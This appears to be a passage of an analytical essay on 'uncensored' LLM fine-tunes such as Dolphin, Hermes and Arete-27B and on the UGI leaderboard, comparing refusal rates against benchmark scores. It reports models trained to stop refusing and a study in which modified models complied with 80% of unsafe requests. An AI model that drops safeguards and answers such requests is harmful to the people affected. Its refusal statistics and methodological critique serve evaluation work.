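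The drop is credible because this is a before-and-after comparison and the makers had every reason to want a better result. It contradicts the idea that a model automatically becomes smarter once it stops refusing. But removing refusals may not have caused the drop. Training heavily on a narrow kind of example can make a model worse at other tasks, and the makers' remedy suggests they suspected this.

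They report that the finished 405B model complied with every request in RefusalBench, a test of willingness, and that testers thought it felt better in general chat than other fine-tunes of its size. They don't give scores for knowledge or reasoning. In *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, a description of a later model reproduced by Iambackup, the makers write that they removed refusals "without compromising performance", but their table shows only the share of prompts each model answered, which doesn't measure intelligence. Dolphin's tiny model answered 100%, the Arcee preview model 77%, Claude Opus 4.1 15% and GPT-5 11%.

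### When an uncensored model refuses

Some early Dolphins also refused requests. In *Model is not uncensored*, a user complains that a Dolphin built on Mistral 7B declined to explain how to make an illegal drug, as earlier versions had. Hartford replied that "uncensored" means only that the instruction data contains no refusals. He blamed the base model's biases, as he did with Llama. To train a model to be uncensored, he would have had to show it many examples of answering questions unethically, which he was unwilling to do.

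The user pointed out that the Mistral base model would complete anything, and suspected that some refusals remained in Dolphin's data. The refusals could plausibly come from either the data or the base model. A filter that looks for particular phrases can miss an unusually worded refusal. A base model may also have been trained on refusals from the web, and may imitate them once it is trained to act as an AI assistant, even if it never refuses when continuing a text.

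Hartford had also tried fine-tuning Mistral's official assistant, but he didn't like the result and went back to the base model. By 2025 Dolphin's makers had reversed both choices, starting from finished assistants and training them on examples of complying with requests that the originals would refuse. The label "uncensored" therefore described what Hartford had left out of the data in the early Dolphin models, but in the later ones it describes behaviour that the makers deliberately trained and measured. Users can't tell from the label alone how often a model will refuse, or whether it builds on an official model's instruction training.

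## Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 against the models they compete with

Hermes is a family of uncensored fine-tunes from Nous Research, an American company that trains open-weight models. Nous publishes its scores beside those of rival models, so its claims are easier to check than Dolphin's. Hermes 3 scores about the same as Meta's official versions of Llama 3.1. Hermes 4 scores far higher on hard reasoning tests, mainly because Nous trained it to reason at length before answering. Official assistants with the same base model and similar training usually score higher still.

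### What "neutrally aligned" means

In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) call their model "neutrally-aligned", by which they mean that it should follow the system prompt and the user's instructions exactly, without refusing on moral grounds. They think guardrails belong in the application that a company builds around a model. They argue that putting guardrails in the model itself can cause an "*a priori* lobotomization of potential lines of thinking".

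This comes closer than anything in Hartford's essay to claiming that refusals make models less intelligent, because it concerns what a model can think and not just what it will do. But the evidence for it is a comparison with Meta's assistant, which was trained on entirely different instruction data from Hermes.

Nous Research trained Hermes 3 from the Llama 3.1 base models on about 390 million tokens of instruction data. General instructions made up 61% of the data, maths 7% and role play 6%. The company filtered out refusals, badly formatted answers and conversations with empty turns, and gave priority to conversations written by the strongest models. Apart from removing refusals, these steps should improve a model whether or not it refuses anything.

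### Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct

Both assistants in each pair below have the same base model. The higher score is in bold.

| Test | Hermes 405B | Meta 405B | Hermes 70B | Meta 70B | Hermes 8B | Meta 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | **61.84** | 58.60 | **56.18** | 48.26 | **41.26** | 40.49 |
| ARC (harder questions) | **69.45** | 66.04 | **65.53** | 63.40 | **58.11** | 55.12 |
| HellaSwag | **90.19** | 88.34 | **88.19** | 86.42 | **82.83** | 80.01 |
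| MuSR | **48.26** | 47.58 | **50.67** | 47.08 | **43.52** | 38.23 |
| OpenBookQA | **48.80** | 48.60 | **49.40** | 47.20 | **47.80** | 43.20 |
| TruthfulQA | **65.57** | 64.83 | **63.29** | 59.91 | **58.69** | 53.99 |
| ARC (easier questions) | **86.24** | 85.40 | 82.95 | **83.67** | **80.05** | 79.71 |
| BoolQ | 88.93 | **89.52** | **88.04** | 87.76 | **84.95** | 84.01 |
| PIQA | **85.96** | 84.93 | **84.44** | 83.73 | 80.25 | **81.01** |
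| GPQA | **44.84** | 42.66 | 37.67 | **40.09** | 29.36 | **30.62** |
| BBH | 75.37 | **76.25** | 67.82 | **69.24** | **52.94** | 48.83 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.93 | **9.17** | **8.99** | 8.93 | 8.27 | **8.39** |
| Winogrande | 86.27 | **86.82** | 83.19 | **85.00** | 77.74 | **77.90** |
| MMLU | 85.02 | **86.14** | 79.09 | **82.27** | 64.79 | **68.05** |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.14 | **63.51** | 47.24 | **52.94** | 32.08 | **35.77** |
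| MATH (hardest level) | 30.85 | **35.98** | 20.80 | **29.24** | 7.48 | **8.91** |
| IFEval | 84.87 | **87.09** | 81.21 | **87.25** | 62.25 | **80.15** |

AGIEval uses questions from exams written for people, such as the SAT and the law school admission test. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. In MT-Bench, an AI judge scores short conversations.

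At every model size, Hermes wins nine tests and Meta's model wins eight. Meta's models always win on broad knowledge (MMLU and MMLU-Pro), hard maths and instruction following, while Hermes always wins on AGIEval and HellaSwag. On MMLU, Hermes 8B trails by 3.3 points, or nearly six standard errors. Its 3-point lead on the harder ARC questions is only about 1.5 standard errors, because that test has far fewer questions than MMLU.

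IFEval, MATH and MT-Bench require written answers, so a refusal would lose marks. If refusals were lowering Meta's scores, Hermes should do best on these benchmarks, but Meta's models win eight of the nine comparisons.

The way Nous chose its final models may also have helped Hermes. Nous made four passes through the data, tested the model after each, and kept the version with the best combined score on a set of public tests. Hermes wins 19 of 30 comparisons on the ten of those tests that are in the table, but only 8 of 21 on the table's other seven tests.

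Several of the 70B model's wins over Meta's depended on Nous keeping the version from the third training pass instead of the fourth. On the harder ARC questions, the third version scored 65.53 and the fourth 60.67, against 63.40 for Meta's model. The fourth version would also have lost on OpenBookQA, PIQA and MT-Bench. The ten tests may also simply suit Hermes.

The 8B model had an extra training stage called direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This raised its TruthfulQA score from 56.43 to 58.69, a gain equal to nearly half of its lead over Meta's model. Nous had already filtered refusals out of the instruction data before this stage, so the filtering probably doesn't explain that part of the lead.

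### How Hermes 4 learned to reason

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as many tokens as Hermes 3's dataset had. About 3.5 million examples contain reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering. These examples are on average five times as long as the others, so they account for roughly 92% of the tokens.

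Many of the traces went through rejection sampling, in which a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and only the successful attempts go into the dataset. Nous used about 1,000 such checkers. One type tests whether an answer follows an instruction, such as writing every third word in French. Another tests whether a request to a software tool has exactly the right contents. The checks keep out wrong answers, but a trace with a faulty step can still pass if its result is right.

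Other examples came from DataForge, a system that turns web pages into tasks. It might rewrite a Wikipedia article as a rap song and then ask for an analysis of it. Because a program can't easily mark such an analysis, Nous used an AI judge to decide whether each answer was good enough. The judge was always a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

Hermes learned to reason partly from DeepSeek-R1, an official reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 scores only 16.7% on Nous's own test of willingness to answer, so it refuses far more often than Hermes does.

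Users can run Hermes 4 in reasoning mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, or in direct mode, where it answers immediately. Both modes use the same weights.

### Hermes 4 405B and its rivals

These are the main results for the largest model, which Nous again trained from Llama 3.1 405B. For models with two modes, the direct score is in brackets.

| Test | Hermes 4 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 235B | Cogito 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (direct only) |
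|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 (73.8) | 97.5 | 97.5 (90.3) | 91.8 (79.3) | 92.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.9 (11.4) | 86.5 | 78.2 (34.1) | 40.8 (17.7) | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 (10.6) | 83.1 | 71.8 (25.1) | 32.7 (9.8) | 42.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4 (28.1) | 71.8 | 65.1 (34.6) | 40.9 (32.2) | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.6 (39.4) | 78.1 | 69.7 (57.7) | 68.2 (56.2) | 68.0 |
| MMLU | 87.2 (73.6) | 90.4 | 89.3 (86.5) | 91.4 (90.4) | 88.6 |
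| MMLU-Pro | 80.6 (58.3) | 84.3 | 83.1 (75.5) | 82.6 (78.3) | 81.6 |
| SimpleQA | 25.8 (22.1) | 22.0 | 10.4 (7.8) | 30.4 (30.2) | 18.6 |

AIME is an American contest for strong secondary school students. LiveCodeBench tests models on programming problems by running their code. GPQA Diamond is a particularly hard subset of GPQA, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

Hermes is strong in reasoning mode, but R1 beats it on every test in the table except SimpleQA. Hermes's lead over Qwen3 on AIME 2024 is about one question out of 30.

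Cogito, from the company Deep Cogito, is another assistant built on Llama 3.1 405B. It refuses far more often than Hermes, scoring 15.4% on Nous's willingness test against Hermes's 57.1%. It scores higher than Hermes on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA but much lower on AIME. The AIME gap is more likely due to the amount and quality of reasoning data than to refusals, because contest maths questions give a model no reason to refuse.

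### How much of the gain comes from reasoning?

Turning on reasoning raises Hermes 4's AIME 2024 score from 11.4 to 81.9. Both scores come from the same weights, so the 70.5-point gain can't come from a difference in what Nous filtered out of the training data.

The comparison with Hermes 3 supports the same conclusion. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 have the same base model, and Nous had already removed refusals from Hermes 3's data. The table also includes Meta's official model where Nous tested it on a similar benchmark.

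| Test | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Hermes 3 405B | Hermes 4 405B, direct | Hermes 4 405B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.1 | 85.0 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 80.6 |
| BBH | 76.3 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 86.3 |
| MuSR | 47.6 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 87.1 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

On MMLU-Pro, Hermes 4's lead over Meta's model divides into a difference between direct answers and a gain from reasoning:

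$$80.6 - 63.5 = (58.3 - 63.5) + (80.6 - 58.3) = -5.2 + 22.3$$

The first term covers every difference between the two models in direct mode, including refusals. It is negative, so on these figures reasoning accounts for the whole lead.

The exact split is uncertain because the scoring methods differ. Nous graded Hermes 4's written replies, while the scores for Hermes 3 and Meta's model appear to come mostly from log-likelihood scoring. Nous may also have underrated direct mode. LLMBase's *Nous* lists 72.9% on MMLU-Pro and 53.6% on GPQA, apparently for direct mode, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Both scores are about 14 points above Nous's own. With the higher figure, reasoning would add only 7.7 points on MMLU-Pro. It would still add about 63 points on AIME 2025, where LLMBase lists 15.3% against 78.1% in reasoning mode.

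Hermes 4's IFEval score, however, fell by 3.4 points when it reasoned. It scored below Meta's model with or without reasoning, even though Nous trained it on the kind of task IFEval tests. The real gap is probably wider, because Nous marked Hermes 4 by the more lenient of IFEval's two standards and Meta's model by the stricter one.

A detail of reasoning training made a large difference to the smallest Hermes 4, the 14B model. On 60% of its LiveCodeBench attempts, the model reached its length limit while still reasoning. Teknium and colleagues then trained it to stop and answer after 30,000 tokens, a change unrelated to refusals. Its score rose from 28.6 to 42.5, a larger gain than any Hermes 3 model achieved over Meta's models.

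### When the official model reasons too

Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct had no reasoning mode, which made it easy for Hermes 4 to beat. Two other Hermes models have official counterparts that reason. Nous built the 14B version of Hermes 4 on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, and the later Hermes 4.3 on ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B. LM Studio's *hermes-4.3-36b* lists Nous's scores for Hermes 4.3, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025) gives the scores for ByteDance's assistant.

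| Test (reasoning mode) | Hermes 4 14B | Official Qwen3 14B | Hermes 4.3 36B | Official Seed-OSS 36B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.4 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 91.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 84.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.2 | 62.0 | 65.5 | 71.4 |
| MMLU | 84.1 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.3 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| SimpleQA | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| IFEval | 74.8 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 85.8 |

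The official models win 13 of the 14 comparisons, and lead by 15 to 22 points on AIME. The Qwen3 comparison is the more reliable of the two because Nous tested both models itself. The official model wins 15 of the 17 ability tests in Nous's table, and Hermes leads only on MuSR and a test of emotional intelligence. ByteDance and Nous each tested their own 36B model with different settings, so small gaps between those two models mean little, but the settings are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 to 20 points on AIME.

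The official models kept their refusals and still outperformed Hermes, which suggests that refusals weren't a serious handicap. The results don't show that refusals make a model better at maths, though. Alibaba and ByteDance probably had better reasoning data, or more training of other kinds.

The SimpleQA scores vary mostly with the base model. Hermes scores 25.8 at 405B, 17.9 at 70B and about 6 or less on the two smaller bases. It never beats the other assistant built on the same base. At 70B, for example, Cogito scores 23.3. This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that a model learns most of its facts before fine-tuning.

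Hermes 4.3 also shows how much scores can change for reasons unrelated to refusals. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training the model twice, once in the usual way and once on computers spread across the internet, with a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights). The second version scored higher on all 12 tests, by 2.2 points on average and by 5.0 on MuSR. Most of Hermes 3's wins over Meta's models were by less than 3 points, so a change in training method could have produced differences of that size.

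### How RefusalBench works

Nous created RefusalBench to measure how willing models are to answer requests. Its researchers wrote 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judges whether each reply is a refusal.

Answering normally earns the credit, but in three categories refusing does. These are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. If $r_i$ is 1 when the model refuses prompt $i$ and 0 when it answers, the score is

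$$S = \frac{100}{166}\left[\sum_{i \in A}(1-r_i) + \sum_{i \in B} r_i\right]$$

where $B$ contains the prompts in those three categories and $A$ contains the rest. If every category had the same number of prompts, a model that answered everything would score about 91%, and one that refused everything would score about 9%.

LM Studio's copy of the model description is therefore slightly wrong to call the score the percentage of questions answered. Dolphin's makers reported 100% for their X1 models. Given the scoring rule, either those models refuse in the three categories or the makers scored the test differently.

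The judge only looks for refusals. If a user asked which two medicines are dangerous together and the model named a harmless pair, it would get the same credit as if it had named the right one. The score is no guide to accuracy, as its relationship with AIME suggests:

| Model (reasoning mode) | RefusalBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 73.5 |
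| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7 | 86.5 |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 40.8 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 | 92.7 |

Of the three Hermes 4 models, the most willing is the worst at maths. The least willing model in the table, gpt-oss-20b, is the best at maths, although it has about a twentieth as many parameters as Hermes 4 405B. Its AIME score is from ByteDance Seed, and the other models' scores are from Nous.

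Willingness also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Hermes 4 14B looks fairly cautious when it answers directly, scoring 39.9%, but very permissive when it reasons first, scoring 74.3%.

Hermes 4.3 scored 74.6%, only 0.3 points above the 74.3% listed for the 14B model in an earlier Nous table. That difference is meaningless with 166 prompts. Nous still announced the score as a new record, comparing it with a "previous best" of 59.5% from the 70B model.

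### Does Hermes 4 outperform ChatGPT?

In its Hermes 4 launch post, Nous Research claimed state-of-the-art maths, coding and reasoning only "for open weight models", which do not include the models behind ChatGPT. VentureBeat's headline, *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*, is a stronger claim than Nous made.

According to a subheading in the article, Hermes 4 also beats ChatGPT and Claude on maths benchmarks. The article gives Hermes's scores on MATH-500 and AIME but no maths score for either rival. The only direct comparison is on RefusalBench, where Hermes 4 scored 57.1%, GPT-4o 17.67% and Claude Sonnet 4 17%. In Nous's report, too, RefusalBench is the only test with scores for OpenAI's models. The headline is right that Hermes 4 answers more of the requests that other models refuse, but the article has no evidence that it is more capable.

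The claim might still be true of an older ChatGPT model. Epoch AI's page on an earlier Hermes, *Hermes 2 Theta Llama-3 70B*, lists OpenAI's May 2024 model, GPT-4o, at 49% on GPQA Diamond and 6% on a mock AIME. With reasoning, Hermes 4 405B scored 70.6% on GPQA Diamond and around 80% on the real AIME. But GPT-4o answers directly, and when Hermes 4 did the same, it scored 39.4% on GPQA according to Nous, or 53.6% according to LLMBase. Its advantage over GPT-4o therefore came largely from reasoning.

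OpenAI had reasoning models of its own by then. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b scored 90.3% in ByteDance's tests, compared with 78.1% for Hermes 4 405B. Hermes was ahead on MMLU, by 87.2% to 81.7%, and far ahead on SimpleQA, as expected of a much larger model. gpt-oss-20b is a small model that anyone can download, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time Nous tested Hermes 4, is unlikely to be worse at maths than gpt-oss-20b.

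Official models have since moved further ahead. Epoch AI now lists top scores of 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on its mock AIME.

### Arete-27B

The latest Nous model listed in LLM Reference's *Nous Research* is Arete-27B, from November 2026, rather than a Hermes model. It starts from an official assistant, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which Nous picked partly because it was the best-performing model that people could run locally. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes retraining it to stop refusing, deflecting or giving the Chinese government's account of politically sensitive subjects. Razzaq's *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (2026) reports that the training used 52.8 million tokens.

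Nous wrote 803 prompts on subjects such as surveillance and freedom of expression. For each prompt, it took two to four facts from a published source and had an AI judge score the answer out of 5 based on whether it included them.

| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Answers adopting the official Chinese line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
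| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |

In this before-and-after comparison, the model became more accurate on these subjects. The gain of 0.66 is far larger than the variation of about 0.03 between repeated runs. This is the best evidence in Nous's work that a model can give better answers once it stops refusing.

Part of the gain may come from Arete being more willing to answer, because a refusal states no facts and scores zero. An answer that contradicts even one of the required facts also scores zero, so Arete could improve without learning anything new if it stopped repeating the official line. It may also have learned some facts, since Nous trained it with help from a stronger teacher model, Inkling, which scores 3.96 on the same test.

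## The UGI Leaderboard and the mixing of willingness with knowledge

The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, scores models on subjects they commonly refuse to discuss. Like the fact scores for Arete, its scores reward both willingness and knowledge. A high score means a model is useful for such questions, but a model can earn one with less knowledge than one that refuses more often.

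One person runs the leaderboard, under the name DontPlanToEnd. About six months after it opened in 2024, the file history of DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard* listed 331 changes and one contributor. In June 2026, DontPlanToEnd's profile page showed about 1,810 likes for the leaderboard, an update ten days earlier and recent requests to test new models.

### The scores in 2024

In late 2024 the test had about 65 questions and tasks, all of them private, in five subjects:

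| Subject | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Unruly | Knowledge of activities that people generally frown upon |
| Internet | Knowledge of online information, from professional to deviant |
| Stats | Giving statistics on uncomfortable topics |
| Writing | Writing and understanding offensive stories and jokes |
| PolContro | Knowledge of politically or socially controversial information |

The overall UGI score was the average of the five subject scores. A model earned the mark for a factual question only if it was willing to answer and answered correctly.

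The leaderboard also had two narrower scores. W/10 (willingness out of 10) measured how far a user could push a model before it went against its instructions, refused or added an ethical disclaimer. I/10 (intelligence out of 10) was the average score on the questions where scores rose most consistently with parameter count.

In *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, a user suggested adding an average of the three scores. The maintainer explained in a reply to Hampetiudo that the W/10 and I/10 scores came from subsets of the UGI questions, so the UGI score already included them. But the UGI score isn't simply the average of the other two, because each subset is small and many UGI questions are in neither.

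A model could therefore have a high UGI score and a low W/10. It might state sensitive facts accurately but refuse to turn them into something it treated as dangerous, or answer correctly and then add a paragraph on why the question was immoral.

The leaderboard's intelligence score, I/10, reflected a model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. Almost every question in the test was meant to provoke a refusal, so a model that knew an answer but declined to give it lost marks. No score on the leaderboard at that time measured knowledge alone.

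The overall score also included abilities that have little to do with refusals. In one task, the model received about 300 of a user's anime ratings and had to predict the user's ratings of other anime. Doing well on this task could slightly improve a model's position in the "uncensored" ranking.

### Plans for a new version

Around the end of 2024, the maintainer proposed a major revision in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*. The most important proposals concerned the intelligence score and the system prompt.

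A user, AphidHf, had objected that I/10 was circular. If the maintainer picks the questions on which large models do best, the score will favour large models, including ones that are not very capable for their size. AphidHf gave Grok and Falcon as examples. The maintainer accepted that there had been little to work with and promised a separate set of ordinary questions that models would have no reason to refuse.

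The system prompt was a harder problem. In 2024 the maintainer tested models with a short prompt that told them to answer regardless of any moral objection, so that they wouldn't lose marks for failing to behave in a way nobody had asked for. But the prompt made a few models refuse more, including Claude 3 Opus, which wouldn't go along with it. A model could therefore score low because of how it reacted to the prompt.

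The maintainer first planned to measure willingness both with and without such a prompt. Running every question twice would have required halving the number of questions, so the maintainer came to favour running the main UGI test without the prompt and giving two W/10 scores, one with the prompt and one without. The aim was to test "the model, not the system prompt".

Some of the other changes are visible in later versions:

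| | Late 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence score | I/10, taken from the sensitive questions | NatInt ("Natural Intelligence"), in use by July 2026 |
| Compression of local models | Q4_K_M, a small format | Q6_K, a larger one, probably from early 2025 |
| Political views | Not measured | Twelve political axes, probably from early 2025 |

The second and third rows come from *Update app.py*, a change to the leaderboard's code. NatInt appears in *UGI Index*, another person's ranking based on the leaderboard's data, and presumably uses the separate questions the maintainer had promised. The index also uses a single W/10 score instead of the planned pair.

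The change in compression probably matters least. Llama 3 8B scored 64.64% on MMLU in the smaller format and 65.06% in the larger one, according to figures a commenter posted in the planning thread. New questions or a new system prompt could easily change a model's score by more, so UGI scores from 2024 and 2026 are not comparable.

### How a model can lead while knowing less

Suppose a test has 100 sensitive questions. Model A would get 60 right if it answered them all, but it refuses half, spread evenly over those it would get right and wrong, so it gets 30 right. Model B would get only 50 right if it answered them all, but it answers 95% of them, so on average it gets 47.5 right.

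| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 60 | 50 |
| Questions it replies to | 50 | 95 |
| Correct replies (its score) | 30 | 47.5 |
| Wrong replies | 20 | 47.5 |
| Refusals | 50 | 5 |

Model B leads by 17.5 points, although it would answer ten fewer questions correctly if both models replied to all of them. As in the calculation for Llama 2 Chat, the score is a model's willingness multiplied by its accuracy when it replies. If A replied as often as B, its score would rise from 30 to 57. The difference in willingness therefore gives B a 27-point advantage, which its lower accuracy reduces by 9.5 to 17.5. Model A would overtake B if it replied to just over 79% of the questions.

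AphidHf proposed measuring willingness and accuracy with the same multiple-choice questions, each with a refusal as one of the options. A model's willingness score would be the share of questions on which it didn't choose the refusal, and its intelligence score would be its accuracy on those questions. The maintainer had planned to drop multiple choice because models can guess correctly, but agreed that it could be useful for W/10. Multiple-choice answers would also be much easier to mark than written replies, though a model that will pick a letter might still refuse to write an explanation.

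### What a refusing model might know

The example states what A knows, but someone who sees only its replies has much less to go on. They see 30 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 refusals. If A knew none of the answers it withheld, it would know 30 in total, and if it knew all of them, it would know 80. In general, if $c$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $r$ is the share refused, the share that the model knows, $K$, satisfies

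$$c \le K \le c + r$$

This assumes that a correct reply isn't a lucky guess and that a wrong one means the model didn't know.

The same reasoning gives B a range of 47.5 to 52.5. A's range extends well below and well above B's, so these results can't show which model knows more. More questions of the same kind wouldn't narrow either range, because the width of each range is the share of questions the model refused.

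AphidHf also suggested calculating intelligence only from the questions that a model answers. This would give A 60% and B 50%, which is correct here because A's refusals are unrelated to its knowledge. Real refusals may not be. If a model declines the more dangerous questions and those are also the more obscure ones, its accuracy on the rest will overstate its knowledge. If it declines questions on subjects where it has enough knowledge to recognise the risk, its accuracy could understate its knowledge.

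The suggestion came with a warning about extreme cases. If ChatGPT refused 62 of 65 questions and got the other three right, a score of 100% would be absurd. It could know the answers to anywhere from about 5% to 100% of the questions.

Asking each question under two conditions can narrow the range. Suppose a different system prompt got A to answer 40 of the 50 questions it had refused, and 24 of those answers were correct. A would then have 54 correct answers in total, and only ten questions would remain unanswered, so the range would shrink to between 54 and 64. The maintainer's compromise would not have provided this information for most questions, because only the willingness questions would have been asked under both conditions.

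### Dolphin, Hermes and their rivals

For Hermes 4, separate tests of willingness and knowledge show fairly clearly which one accounts for the advantage uncensored fine-tunes have on combined scores. The table uses Nous's reasoning-mode results, with its RefusalBench score for willingness and MMLU for general knowledge. The last column multiplies the two to roughly imitate a combined score, but the products are not UGI scores.

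| Assistant | Base model | Willingness | Knowledge | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B | 74.3 | 84.1 | 62.5 |
| Official Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 84.7 | 35.7 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 57.1 | 87.2 | 49.8 |
| Cogito 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 15.4 | 91.4 | 14.1 |

In both pairs, Hermes has a much higher product but a lower knowledge score. At 14B, its whole lead comes from willingness. If it had been only as willing as the official Qwen3, its product would have been 35.5, slightly below Qwen3's. Cogito isn't Meta's official model, but it shows how much a combined score can understate the knowledge of a model that refuses a lot.

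Dolphin X1 8B probably fits the same pattern. Its makers report 95.96% for willingness and 62.7% for MMLU, which gives a product of 60.2. Nous measured Meta's official 8B assistant at 68.05% on MMLU, so it would need to answer more than 88% of the willingness prompts for a higher product. That is unlikely because Dolphin's makers chose prompts that models commonly refuse. The two MMLU scores come from different testers, so the knowledge gap is less certain than the one for Hermes.

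The effect of willingness could be even larger for other models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests and unmodified ones with 19.2%. If both groups knew half of the answers, and their refusals didn't depend on what they knew, a test combining willingness and knowledge would give them about 40 and 10 points out of 100. A reader might conclude that the modified models knew four times as much, even though both groups knew the same amount.

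These calculations are limited because MMLU mostly covers ordinary academic subjects. An uncensored fine-tune could learn sensitive facts from its training data that the official model never learned, and MMLU would not measure that gain. A combined score would, but it would mix the gain with the effect of willingness.

### When a combined score is the right one

Someone choosing a model needs it to be both willing to answer and knowledgeable. A historian writing about a drug epidemic can't rely on a model that has learned the figures but refuses to give them, or on one that makes them up. Model B would give the historian 47.5 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 30 from Model A. If only correct answers matter, B is the better choice and the UGI score ranks the models correctly.

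But B would also give 47.5 wrong answers, compared with A's 20, and the score takes no account of them. If each wrong answer cancels out a share $\lambda$ of a correct one, the models are worth

$$A = 30 - 20\lambda, \qquad B = 47.5 - 47.5\lambda$$

The two are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.64. A historian who checks every figure might penalize wrong answers less than that and choose B. Someone who relies on the answers without checking them might do better with A, despite its refusals.

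The author of *UGI Index* wants a model that has a lot of uncensored information, is intelligent, writes well and obeys the user. The index combines these as

$$\left(3 \times \text{UGI} + 2 \times \text{NatInt} + \text{Writing}\right) \times \text{W/10}$$

The author calls the formula a personal rule of thumb for choosing a model to run at home, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But it weights willingness heavily, because the UGI score already depends on willingness. If A and B had W/10 scores of 5 and 9.5, B's score on the UGI part of the formula would rise from about 1.6 times A's to about 3 times. The multiplication also reduces the credit for NatInt, so a model that refuses half of the sensitive requests loses half of its marks for ordinary intelligence, even if it never refuses an ordinary question.

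NatInt alone would be a better guide than either combined score to whether refusals make a model less intelligent, though it would still compare two whole models.

### How precise is W/10?

AphidHf noticed that the W/10 scores in 2024 were all rounded multiples of 10/11, and inferred that they came from just 11 questions. Each question was worth about 0.9 points.

AphidHf recommended showing a range for each score. The usual standard error is no use for a perfect score, because it comes out as zero, as if 11 questions had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a model that passes a share $p$ of $n$ questions, the interval is

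$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% range. With 11 questions, it gives these results:

| Questions passed | W/10 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 7.4 to 10 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 6.2 to 9.8 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 5.2 to 9.5 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 4.3 to 9.0 |

The maintainer at first doubted that there was anything to take a standard deviation of, since every model got the same questions and, with nearly deterministic settings, usually gave the same answers each time. AphidHf replied with a thought experiment in which another DontPlanToEnd writes a new test on the same subjects. A model that scored 9.1 on the first test might well score 10 on the second. The 11 questions are a sample of all the sensitive requests a user might make, and the range reflects how much a score could vary by chance depending on which ones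 are in the test.

If people use the score to predict how a model will treat their own requests, it is right to treat the 11 questions as a sample of all such requests. A model that would answer 80% of those requests has about a 9% chance of answering all 11 questions and appearing perfectly willing.

It is doubtful that even a 7.3 can be distinguished from a 10, although AphidHf thought it could. The two scores are three questions apart, and if two equally willing models disagree on three questions, all three will favour the same model a quarter of the time.

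The overall score used more questions but was still imprecise. With 65 equally weighted questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 6 points. A lead of a few points over an official chat model could therefore be due to chance rather than to greater willingness or knowledge.

The choice of questions matters as well as their number. AphidHf suggested arranging them by sensitivity, starting with a mundane topic such as speeding and adding milder questions if the most restrictive model refused everything. Without such a range, two official models could both score close to zero even if one of them would answer most of what people ask.

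### One judge and private questions

In 2024 the maintainer put the questions to every model by hand, according to the answer razvanab received in *Last Update*. The plans for the new version included automating this. Hand testing is slow, and it leaves one person to judge how willing each written reply is.

The taste of the maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, affected the writing score more directly. Each model wrote one short story, which the maintainer rated from 0 to 1. A statistical model then learned to predict these ratings from 13 measures of language, and its predictions counted towards the UGI score. An official assistant could therefore lose points for prose features the maintainer disliked. The maintainer acknowledged that a ranking based on one story was imperfect and planned to stop scoring stories by hand.

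One user in the planning thread had found Tiger Gemma v2 less censored than UnslopNemo v2, but the leaderboard gave UnslopNemo the higher willingness score. The maintainer said the cause of the mismatch was hard to diagnose but could be the small number of questions, the system prompt or the model settings.

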